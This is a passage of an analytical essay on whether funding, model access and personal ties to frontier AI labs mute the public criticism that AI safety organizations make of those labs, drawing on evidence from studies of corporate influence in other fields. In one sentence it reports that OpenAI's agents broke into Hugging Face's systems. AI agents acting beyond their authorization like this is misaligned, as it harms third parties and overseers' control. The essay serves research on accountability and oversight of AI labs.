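# Do AI safety organizations with ties to frontier labs criticize them less? The evidence

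## The claim, and the kinds of ties between safety groups and labs

AI safety organizations are research institutes, evaluators, advocacy groups and charities that work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Much of their work concerns frontier labs, the handful of companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Safety organizations test these companies' models, grade their safety policies, propose laws to regulate them and sometimes denounce them. Many of them also depend on the labs. Some take grants from a lab or from people who own shares in one, some need a lab's permission to test its models, and some have close personal links to people who work there.

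Critics of ties between AI safety organizations and frontier labs claim that a tie causes an organization to criticize labs less than it would have without the tie. This is the muting hypothesis. A lab tie here means any link that gives a lab or its investors something to withhold, whether money, model access, contracts, jobs or equity. The hypothesis includes self-censorship, such as a director cutting a sharp paragraph because a grant is coming up for renewal, as well as cases where someone at a lab or a foundation asks for silence.

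No one can observe the same organization both with and without its tie. What researchers can compare is tied groups, which have at least one documented lab tie, and untied groups, for which a search has found none. The trouble with that comparison is easy to write down. Let Y₁ be the amount of criticism a group publishes with a tie, Y₀ the amount it would publish without one, and E an average over groups. Then

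E[Y₁ | tied] − E[Y₀ | untied] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | tied] + (E[Y₀ | tied] − E[Y₀ | untied])

The left side is the observable gap between tied and untied groups. The first term on the right is the effect of the tie, which the muting hypothesis predicts to be negative. The bracket is the gap that would exist if no group had ties. Suppose that tied groups average four critical statements a year and untied groups average ten. If the tied groups would have published five without their ties, muting explains one statement of the six-statement gap, and other causes explain the remaining five.

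There are three main candidates for that other cause. The first is selection, since funders and labs may choose groups that were already mild, or fierce critics may refuse the ties. The second is strategy, since a group may keep its complaints private because it believes private pressure changes a lab's conduct more than public criticism does. The third is that a group's staff may sincerely think better of the labs, or of one lab, than the critics do. Strategy is not always a separate cause, because a group may have adopted its quiet strategy to keep a funder, in which case the tie reduces criticism through the strategy.

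### What a lab or its investors could withhold

A grant from a lab is the most direct tie, because the funder is also a company the group might criticize. The largest documented grant went to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the group $40 million in 2026. Anthropic could decline to give again. When it announced its support, Anthropic argued that good AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like itself. The policies may well have that effect, but a group can campaign for rules on every lab and still avoid naming its donor when the donor misbehaves, so support for regulation and criticism of a particular company need to be measured separately.

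Some lab money reaches safety researchers through an intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up an AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with those members and philanthropic partners. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at over $10 million. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, managed it at first. OpenAI also put $7.5 million into the Alignment Project, a British research grant program. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute oversees the choice of projects, and OpenAI said its contribution would not influence that choice. A lab can stop paying into such a pool, but it can less easily punish one grantee. Other lab money goes directly to safety groups. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*,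 an entry in a funder database, lists two grants from OpenAI's own nonprofit, in 2024 and 2025, to the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a widely signed statement on extinction risk from AI.

Grants from people who hold equity in a lab are an indirect tie. The lab has no say in them, but the donor stands to lose if criticism damages the lab. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given $150 million since 2019. Both figures come from *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box. Tallinn has said that his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and has acknowledged that the amount he gives rises and falls with his net worth. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in Anthropic's May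 2021 round. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, run the foundation Good Ventures, the main source of money for Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety work. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, so his giving depends much less on Anthropic's success than Anthropic employees' giving does.

Redwood Research, a technical safety lab that had received roughly $25 million from Open Philanthropy over the years, shows what a withdrawal of funding might look like. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The tax filing gives no reason for the drop, which may only mark the end of a grant cycle, and nothing suggests it was a punishment. Still, an organization that can lose its income for a year when one or two donors don't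 give has reason to keep those donors in mind. Redwood had reserves to draw on, which many smaller groups lack.

Gifts from lab employees are a newer worry. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of its models, to recommend outside review of safety claims by bodies with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, said soon afterward that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) quotes him and compares the nonprofits' rules on such gifts. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and told Transformer that it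 has been stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, does accept money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had published no policy on donations from lab employees.

METR refuses money from the labs but still depends on them for access to their models. It has tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it says no law requires the companies to allow this. Losing access is arguably a worse threat than losing a grant, because a group can look for another donor, but only Anthropic can provide access to an unreleased Anthropic model. Investigations of accidents raise the same problem. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI chose the outside analysts. Stan (2026) recounts in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the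 AI IPOs* that Redwood was one of the two groups OpenAI brought in. A harsh report could hurt a group's chances of being invited again, but so could a reputation for softness, which would make the group's findings useless to the lab as well.

Shared staff and family are the least direct tie and the hardest to measure. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, and a company spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that he was working on the scaling policy and other safety planning. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job has influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but also no mechanism that would prevent it. Zachary Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, and Anthropic published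 the trust chair's thanks to him for helping to build it. Someone in such a position could lose a future job, an invitation or a friend's good opinion. These losses leave no record, so studies of whether ties to labs mute criticism tend to count grants.

### The money in late 2026

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. Recipients include Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving ($160 million), Redwood (more than $70 million over two years), and Epoch AI ($68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient had given it over the previous four). Coefficient has conceded that the field's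 philanthropic money is concentrated in its hands and has urged other donors to contribute.

The donors most likely to do so own shares in labs. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes describes the three places where Anthropic's charitable money is held.

- The company put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund that it wholly owns, a stake worth about $74 billion on November 23. It has announced no timetable for paying anything out.
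- Employees have pledged stock worth an estimated $23 billion, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares from the company at $95 a share.
- The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values the promise at $112 billion at the offering price, but Anthropic's own filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

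Almost none of this money has reached a safety organization. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until late that year. Not all of the money is meant for AI safety, since global health and animal welfare are also strong candidates for these donors' gifts. Gifts from this pool therefore did not cause any differences in criticism in the record up to 2026, but the expectation of gifts might have. Coefficient writes that it is expanding organizations now partly so that they can use a coming surge in donations. A group that has doubled its payroll in the hope of gifts from Anthropic donors has a reason to be tactful even before it receives any money.

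A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026). Only part of that money is for AI safety. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's AI resilience program, said the program was preparing more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. His *Resilience in the age of AI* lists independent institutions to evaluate model safety among the things the field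 needs. An evaluator that took this money would be assessing a company its funder controls, a tie nearly as direct as a grant from the lab itself.

Stan concludes from figures like these that funding for independent scrutiny of the labs increasingly rises and falls with the labs' valuations. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. If Stan is right, even a group with no lab donor today has an indirect financial interest in the labs' valuations.

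### Sorting the organizations

The table places eleven organizations by their closest documented tie, starting with the most direct.

| Organization | Closest documented tie | What complicates its place |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | $40 million from Anthropic in 2026 | Campaigns for rules that would bind Anthropic |
| Center for AI Safety | Two grants from OpenAI's nonprofit | Nearly half its operating revenue in 2022–2023 came from Open Philanthropy, per *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
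| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large labs | Its $68 million from Coefficient Giving makes it less reliant on them |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million from Coefficient Giving; OpenAI brought it in to investigate a breach | Did that investigation without being part of the lab |
| Resolution | $160 million from Coefficient Giving | Too new to have a record of criticism |
| Transformer (news outlet) | Coefficient Giving is its main funder | Its publisher, Tarbell, refuses money from frontier AI companies and their employees |
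| SaferAI | Tallinn is its main funder; an Anthropic researcher advises it | Has lowered Anthropic's score three times |
| MIRI | Past donations from Tallinn | Wants frontier development halted |
| METR | Access to unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models | Refuses lab money |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Its chief executive served on Anthropic's trust | Works on many causes besides AI |
| PauseAI US | None found | Its director says Coefficient Giving will not fund it |

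Whether a group counts as tied to a lab depends on the definition of a tie, and the table does not settle which definition to use. If only money directly from a lab counts, METR is untied and the Center for AI Safety is tied. If access also counts, METR is tied too. If grants from Coefficient Giving count, most of the professional field is tied. That leaves only a few protest and advocacy groups untied, and they differ from the rest in almost every other way too. Comparing the two sets would reveal little about the effect of ties, since the untied groups exist to protest.

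Tallinn is the clearest example of why a simple sorting by ties to labs is unreliable. He has a large financial interest in Anthropic and, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, is also an observer on its board. Yet he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he has long donated to MIRI. His stated funding priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, none of which would obviously help an AI company's shareholders.

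Of the groups he funds, SaferAI judges Anthropic most directly, because it grades twelve AI companies on their risk management. Anthropic consistently ranks first, which is what we would expect if the funding muted criticism. But Anthropic may deserve first place, and SaferAI has also cut its score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* treats the arrangement as improper regardless of the ratings, and notes that SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. That is a fair complaint about governance, but the downgrades are stronger evidence on muting than the missing policy, and they count against it.

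### Who asserts muting, and who denies it

The most general statement of the charge is also in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which holds that dependence on funding "creates a ceiling on criticism". Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has been blunter, and has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her organization money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in the field argue about funding, one user predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". (Transformer, which reported both remarks, disclosed its own funding from Coefficient Giving in the same article.)

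Elmore and the forum user are both talking about which groups donors choose to fund. If they are right, critical groups stay poor and mild groups grow, so the field as a whole criticizes labs less even if no single organization softens its criticism. That would matter a good deal to the public, but it would be selection rather than muting as defined above. People who make the accusation and people who deny it often confuse the two.

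Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy made grants in AI governance and policy, gave the fullest denial from a funder. In late 2024 he wrote that frontier AI companies were creating enormous risks, that their precautions were inadequate, and that people should criticize specific reckless behavior. He said that several of Open Philanthropy's grantees regularly criticize leading AI companies in their official communications, as do many of their senior employees, though in his view "too infrequently". He also said that organizations he had helped to fund regularly propose policies that nearly all the frontier companies seem to oppose, and that outsiders' guesses about why Open Philanthropy had turned someone down were mostly wrong. He later posted a colleague's list of examples.

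Muehlhauser was speaking for a funder accused of muting its grantees, so his word alone is weak evidence, but his claim that several grantees regularly criticize the labs is specific enough to check. Such criticism shows that the funding does not silence grantees completely, though few serious critics had alleged that it did. It does not show whether those grantees would have said more with a different funder. His "too infrequently" is consistent with muting, but equally consistent with a field full of people who think quiet persuasion works or who like the labs more than he does.

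## How the effect of corporate money on speech has been measured in other fields

Researchers who study charities, newspapers and scientists that take corporate money also cannot observe what the recipients would have said without it, but some have partly worked around this. Their best studies compare the same organization in years with and without a grant, or compare the way many organizations treated the same kind of event.

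### Grants and comments on federal rules

Before a US federal agency can finalize a rule, it has to publish a proposal, take public comments, usually for 30 to 60 days, and consider them. Companies comment, and so do nonprofits such as charities, research institutes and civil rights groups, which regulators may find more credible because they have nothing to sell. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) used these comments to test whether nonprofits comment differently after a company gives them money.

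The researchers started from the 1,397 companies that appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500 between 1995 and 2016, and found charitable foundations belonging to 532 of them. A foundation must list its grants above $5,000 on a public tax form. The form doesn't include recipients' identification numbers, so the researchers matched recipients to a master list of American nonprofits by name, city and state. They then collected 981,232 comments by organizations from 2003 to 2016 on regulations.gov, the government's comment website. The final sample contained 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received a corporate grant and had commented on at least one rule.

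The study measured co-commenting, which is when a company and a nonprofit comment on the same rule in the same year. Most companies and nonprofits have nothing to do with each other, so co-commenting occurred in only 0.175% of the combinations of a company, a nonprofit and a year. Where the company had given the nonprofit a grant in that year or the year before, the rate was 1.167 percentage points higher, an increase of more than six times the base rate. But a drug company's foundation is likely to give to health charities, and both the company and the charities are likely to comment on health rules. Much of this association would therefore exist even if the grants had no effect.

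To remove it, the researchers estimated a model of this form:

C(f,g,t) = β · D(f,g,t) + α(f,g) + γ(t) + error

C is 1 if company f and nonprofit g commented on the same rule in year t, and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the company's foundation gave to the nonprofit in that year or the year before. α(f,g) is a separate constant for each pair of company and nonprofit, which economists call a fixed effect. It accounts for anything about the pair that doesn't change over the period, such as a shared industry or shared politics. γ(t) is a constant for each year, which accounts for anything that affects all pairs equally that year. β is therefore estimated from changes within pairs, and measures whether a company and a nonprofit comment together more often in the year of a grant or the year after than in their other years.

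| What the model holds constant | Rise in co-commenting with a recent grant (percentage points) | Rise relative to the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| The year | 1.167 | 667% |
| The year, and how active each company and each nonprofit is | 0.727 | 415% |
| The year, and everything stable about each pair | 0.133 | 76% |
| The above, and each organization's own ups and downs from year to year | 0.080 | 46% |

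The 76% in the third row is the study's headline result. It is a large effect, but the pair constants removed almost nine-tenths of the raw association. If the remaining 0.133 points is the true effect of the grants, the part removed reflects stable affinity between donors and recipients. Comparing tied and untied AI safety groups at a single moment also risks mistaking affinity for the effect of money, though the size of the error may differ.

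The timing of the grants supports a causal reading. In the strictest model, grants made in the year after a comment did not predict co-commenting, so companies do not appear to have been rewarding nonprofits that had already helped them. But fixed effects cannot remove causes that change over time. If a charity appoints a director who admires the company, the appointment may lead to both a grant and a friendly comment. The method also misses the effects of funding that never changes, because a nonprofit that receives a grant from the same company every year contributes nothing to β, even if the money has changed what it publishes.

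### Did the grants buy the comments?

Bertrand and colleagues next compared what the companies and nonprofits wrote. Their software turned each comment into a vector of numbers summarizing its vocabulary, with extra weight on words that few documents contain, and measured the similarity of two comments by the angle between their vectors. With the pair constants included, a nonprofit's comment was 6.1% of a standard deviation more similar to the company's after a grant. This shift is small, and if similarity scores follow a bell curve, it would move a typical pair of comments from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The estimate is also imprecise, and is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level.

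Comments can use similar words and still disagree, so the researchers also compared their sentiment. They scored how negative each comment was, using a list of negative words developed for financial documents, and found that a grant made the company's and nonprofit's scores neither more nor less similar. They take this as evidence that the similar wording does not hide opposing messages. However, a count of negative words cannot distinguish a complaint that a rule is too strict from a complaint that it is too weak. An analyst looking for muting who scored only the tone of these comments would have concluded that the grants made no difference, even though grants predicted which rules the nonprofits commented on.

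This pattern could arise because nonprofits change what they tell regulators in return for money, or because companies fund groups that already agree with them and could not otherwise afford to comment. Bertrand and colleagues doubt that the second explanation accounts for everything, because a nonprofit's comments resembled the donor's more after a grant than at other times. They concede that a company could produce this result without influencing anyone, but it would have to notice when a nonprofit happened to agree with it and send the money then. That may be more plausible than it sounds, since large companies employ specialists in Washington who watch the agencies daily and organize allies for each campaign. The companies had something to gain under either explanation. When a recent grantee had commented on the same rule, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was closer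 to the company's own comment by 16% of a standard deviation.

One of the study's examples is the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that works for better access to housing and credit in minority communities. Bank of America gave it $150,000 in 2010, and in 2011 both organizations objected that a proposed mortgage-lending rule would shut out borrowers who could not make a large down payment. In Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier*, the institute's chief executive, Debra Gore-Mann, replied that funding had never influenced how it advocates, and that banks' comments resemble its recommendations when its advocacy has succeeded. The similarity scores cannot disprove her explanation, because they would be the same whichever organization had followed the other.

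### Silence about a donor

Muting, the absence of speech that would hurt a donor, is harder to detect in a database of comments than co-commenting, which is speech that may help one. When a group doesn't comment, the database doesn't show whether it held back or had no interest in the rule.

The soft-drink industry provides some of the clearest individual cases. Save the Children campaigned for soda taxes in five American cities and states, but dropped the effort in 2010, after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009. The American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry had described soft drinks as "a significant factor" in tooth decay. Around the time of a $1 million gift from Coca-Cola's foundation, it began calling the scientific evidence "unclear".

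Bertrand and colleagues also describe cases in which donors withdrew money from critics. Philip Morris's funding for the national YWCA ended after the organization signed a public letter criticizing tobacco marketing. When the St. Louis branch of the NAACP asked Peabody Coal about a missing grant, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends", and complained about what the branch had told the Environmental Protection Agency about coal. One such reply could make many other grantees careful about criticizing their donors.

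These cases are strong evidence that muting happens, but we can't tell from them how often. Journalists, campaigners and litigants went looking for them, and had little reason to report on a charity that took soda money and kept its position. Daniel Aaron and Michael Siegel, whose work is the source of the Save the Children case, found 95 national health organizations that took money from the two soda companies between 2011 and 2015. They did not examine whether the money changed the organizations' public positions.

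Newspaper coverage of car recalls allows a more systematic test. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, published in *Management Science*, covers American newspapers from 2000 to 2014. The newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised more regularly in their pages over the previous two years. Readers want to know that their cars may be dangerous, while manufacturers would prefer no coverage, so a newspaper that leaves out a recall is unlikely to be doing so to please its readers. A recall is also the same event for every newspaper, so its seriousness cannot explain why one paper reports it and another does not. Because the study measured the amount of coverage, it could detect stories that a newspaper never ran, which a study of the tone of published articles would miss.

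### A change of subject

An organization can also respond to a tie by changing what it talks about while keeping the same tone. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for signs of this in 295 papers on social media published in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for links between the papers' 1,210 authors and four companies that own social media platforms: Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. They counted a paper as tied if any author had received funding from one of the companies, worked for it or collaborated with its employees within the three to five years covered by the journal's disclosure rules.

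By this definition, 49% of the papers had ties, but readers could learn of a tie from only 20% of them. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one disclosable tie.

The researchers then grouped the papers into five topics by shared references. If ties were unrelated to topic, about half the papers on each topic would have had them. That was roughly true of mental health, social network analysis and political behavior. Papers with ties were more common than expected in research on how people share misinformation, and scarce in research on platform dynamics, the topic most likely to reveal harms that come from the platforms themselves.

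In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe a version of this pattern they call industrial distraction, in which a company funds real and sometimes important research on other causes of the harm its product does. Coca-Cola funded work on the link between inactivity and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted work on the link between asbestos and lung cancer. In technology research, the equivalent is studying what users do wrong instead of how the product works.

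An organization can mute its criticism by changing topics, and tone scores don't detect this. Suppose a policy group publishes ten reports a year, six about the conduct of AI labs and four about criminals who misuse AI, and each report on the labs contains four criticisms of them. The group then takes a lab's money, and the next year it publishes two reports on the labs and eight on criminals. Each report on the labs still contains four criticisms and is as harsh as before, but the group's criticisms of labs have fallen from 24 a year to 8. To see the fall, a researcher has to count everything the group publishes, including the reports that never mention a lab.

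Whether such a change is muting depends on its cause. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make no causal claim about the social media papers. The companies' support may have changed what scientists chose to study, which would be muting, or the companies may have supported scientists who already preferred topics convenient for the companies, which would be selection. The researchers compared topics and did not follow individual scientists before and after their first tie to a company, so their data fit both explanations.

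The researchers also found that the label "untied" can be unreliable. For academics who had edited the papers, they could compare public funding records with the editors' CVs. The public records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor, so some of the authors they counted as independent probably had ties too. Such mistakes make tied and untied people look more alike than they are, and the same would happen with AI safety groups. People with ties can still speak out, however. Two of the four researchers belong to a University of Washington center that has received money and cloud computing credits from Microsoft, one of the companies they investigated.

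### Industry money in AI research

Studies of AI research have mostly measured how common ties to companies are rather than their effects. The best known, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), compared tech companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Abdalla and Abdalla examined the CVs and websites of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding sources they could establish, 77 had received a grant or award directly from a large technology company. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58%) had. When they added graduate funding and past employment, 32 of the 33 had some financial link.

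Another 16 ethics professors published too little information to classify, so the true share with direct funding could be as low as 39% or as high as 71%. The share among all AI professors with known funding was also 58%, which gives no sign that the companies had singled out ethics researchers. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that the money distorts research whatever the companies' intention, and do not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone. They documented widespread funding that could mute criticism, but did not test whether professors with company funding write less critical papers than professors without it. They also note that critical research often requires access to the companies' systems, which puts academics in much the same position as METR.

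Industry funding looks much rarer under a narrower definition. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that about 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 acknowledged industry funding. They counted only funding acknowledged in the paper, whereas Abdalla and Abdalla counted any award in a professor's career. The industry-funded papers were more likely to be highly cited, and increasingly cited one another. Neither finding shows whether the papers criticized their funders.

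Labs can also shape a field without funding outside researchers. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), companies published fewer papers on generative AI than universities did between 2020 and March 2025. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations for research on safety and reliability than leading academic institutions. Independent researchers who build on the most cited work may study the labs' preferred problems without taking their money. A comparison of researchers with and without lab ties would miss this influence because it affects both groups.

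### What carries over to AI safety groups

Research on the environmental movement provides more direct evidence that a company's tie to one group can affect how other groups treat it. Odziemkowska and McDonnell (2024), in *Ripple effects*, studied 136 environmental organizations and 600 American companies. Companies that collaborated with a well-connected group, or with one known for confrontation, afterward faced fewer protests, boycotts and lawsuits from the movement. To account for selection, the study used differences in willingness to collaborate that were unrelated to existing conflict. Odziemkowska and McDonnell think that groups share favorable information about the company with one another. If so, some of the drop in opposition may be deserved. If AI safety groups behave similarly, a lab that works closely with one respected evaluator could soften criticism from groups with no tie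 to the lab. Comparing tied and untied groups would then understate the total effect of lab ties.

The source of the money is a greater obstacle to applying these results to AI safety groups. Most of these groups' funding comes from people who invested in labs, and very little comes from the labs themselves. The closest equivalent would be large personal gifts by executives, which Bertrand and colleagues left out because they could not trace them, and even that equivalent is loose. A corporate foundation can give money to advance its company's position on a particular rule, whereas an investor like Tallinn, who also wants limits on AI development, may be glad when grantees criticize the labs. The 76% figure is therefore a better guide to direct grants, such as Anthropic's to Public First Action, than to grants from Coefficient Giving. The social media research is a closer match for groups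 like METR, because social media researchers depend on the platforms for data and were more often tied to them by past collaboration than by funding.

AI safety groups may also be harder to influence than the typical recipient of corporate charity. Bertrand and colleagues found that grants were less likely to prompt comments from research or policy nonprofits, though the statistical evidence was weak. A plausible reason is that a children's charity can stop supporting soda taxes and continue its main work, but a group founded to reduce the dangers of frontier AI can hardly stop discussing the companies that build it. If ties to a lab make such a group less critical, the effect is more likely to appear in which practices it investigates and which labs it names.

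An effect of that kind would be hard to detect among AI safety organizations because there are so few of them. The main estimates in the rulemaking study use 122 million combinations of company, nonprofit and year. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/d² independent observations on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. For a difference as small as the 6.1% shift in wording, it would need about 4,300 on each side. With twenty tied groups and twenty untied ones, the smallest difference it could reliably detect would be about 0.9 standard deviations, nearly fifteen times as large. Hundreds of documents from one group would amount to fewer independent observations, because they reflect the same staff, strategy and opinions. Following each group through changes in its funding would control for its stable opinions, but a group that has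 had the same main funder since it was founded has no earlier period to compare.

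## Counting critical public statements

The simplest test of the muting hypothesis is to count how often groups with and without ties to the labs criticize them in public. The most direct data so far are examples that Luke Muehlhauser posted after some readers doubted that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticized the labs much. A colleague had gathered the examples, and Muehlhauser called them a "convenience sample", meaning that the colleague took whatever was easy to find.

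### Who is on the list

Of the list's 32 links, 29 lead to posts on X from the personal accounts of 18 people. Another is to an essay by Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, on Anthropic's attempts to interpret the inner workings of its models. The remaining two are to an open letter in which current and former lab employees asked for a right to warn the public about dangers, and to the AI Safety Index, for which the Future of Life Institute had outside experts grade several labs. Muehlhauser included these two because several grantees had signed the letter and graded labs for the index.

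A reader soon questioned two of the posts, which came from Kelsey Piper and Sigal Samuel, journalists at Vox's Future Perfect section. Muehlhauser withdrew them after his colleague found that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect. The reader also questioned a post by Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, a technical safety group. That post stayed because the center had taken Open Philanthropy's money in 2022, although it had avoided doing so for a time because of conflicts of interest. A funder's own staff misclassified two people out of 18, so outside researchers working from public records should expect to misclassify more. Studies also have to record when each tie began and ended, since funding can change as the center's did.

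Without the two withdrawn posts, the list breaks down as follows.

| Author | Where the criticism appeared | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy staff (Trevor Levin, Alex Lawsen and Max Nadeau) | Personal X accounts | 4 |
| Thirteen people listed as grantees or as staff of grantees | Personal X accounts | 23 |
| Stephen Casper, also one of the thirteen | Essay on the Alignment Forum | 1 |
| Expert graders, some of them grantees | AI Safety Index | 1 |
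| Current and former lab employees, some of them grantees | Open letter | 1 |

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, wrote six of the 27 remaining posts, more than a fifth. Nobody else wrote more than two.

### Official and personal speech

Muehlhauser's original claim covered grantees' official communications as well as their senior employees. The list supports the part about employees but includes almost no official communications. The AI Safety Index is an official publication of the Future of Life Institute, but it is on the list because of the individuals who did the grading.

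A tie could affect an organization's official statements and its staff's personal posts differently. An organization that worries about a funder or about model access can keep its reports polite and let its staff complain on X, where it can disown what they write. A study of official statements alone would then overstate how much criticism the tie had removed, while a study that pooled the two might miss the change. The two are also harder to separate for an organization's leaders. When Gleave criticizes a lab from a personal account, people at the lab know who runs FAR AI, and they could hold the post against the organization as easily as a press release.

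Tied groups do criticize labs officially, sometimes sharply. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Gleave, wrote as FAR AI researchers about what leading labs disclose about safety tests. A lab can test a model before adding safeguards, to learn what the model can do, or afterward, to learn how well the safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues found that labs rarely do both, that they have no standard methods, and that their reported results are "often too vague to inform policy". They recommended that governments require labs to disclose both sets of results to approved public bodies. The paper is missing from Muehlhauser's list because it appeared later.

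The list could apparently have included an earlier example, a 2024 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety that criticized Anthropic. A reader's comment under the newsletter disputes its points on a co-founder's doubts about some AI policies, the company's membership in the trade group TechNet, and a report that it had not given outsiders a chance to test a model before release. The reader thought the newsletter unfair and wanted it updated. Whether or not the criticism was fair, an organization that got much of its income from Open Philanthropy had published it under its own name. Including a few such items would have been a better answer to the doubters than adding another dozen posts on X.

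### Two bursts of criticism

The number in the address of an X post contains the time of posting. To recover it, one divides the number by 2²², drops the remainder, and adds a constant:

milliseconds since January 1, 1970 = ⌊post number ÷ 4,194,304⌋ + 1,288,834,974,657

The division removes the 22 binary digits that X uses to distinguish posts made at the same instant. The constant is the moment in November 2010 when X's system starts counting. For one of the listed posts by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, the formula gives 22:48 Universal Time on May 17, 2024.

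All 29 posts date from 2024, and 22 of them fall into two short periods, with 13 between May 17 and June 6 and nine between September 25 and October 1. Muehlhauser withdrew Samuel's post, which was one of those nine. The 27 posts that remain span 300 days, from February 12 to December 7, and 21 of them date from the 28 days in the two periods. The people on the list produced about 34 times as many of the listed posts per day during those periods as outside them.

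The first period began in the week that OpenAI lost the two leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike both left on May 14, the day after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model. Leike explained on May 17 that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership over its core priorities for "quite some time" (Fortune, 2024). *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a log updated as the news came in, also records his complaints that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". On the same day, Vox reported that departing employees who refused to sign a promise never to criticize OpenAI risked losing their equity. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken anyone's vested equity.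 He also denied having known of the provision, Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*.

More critical statements followed. On May 28, Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that fired Altman in November 2023, a few days before he returned, gave a long interview on The TED AI Show, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). The open letter about the right to warn came out on June 4. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* covers both the letter and former Superalignment team member Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of being fired.

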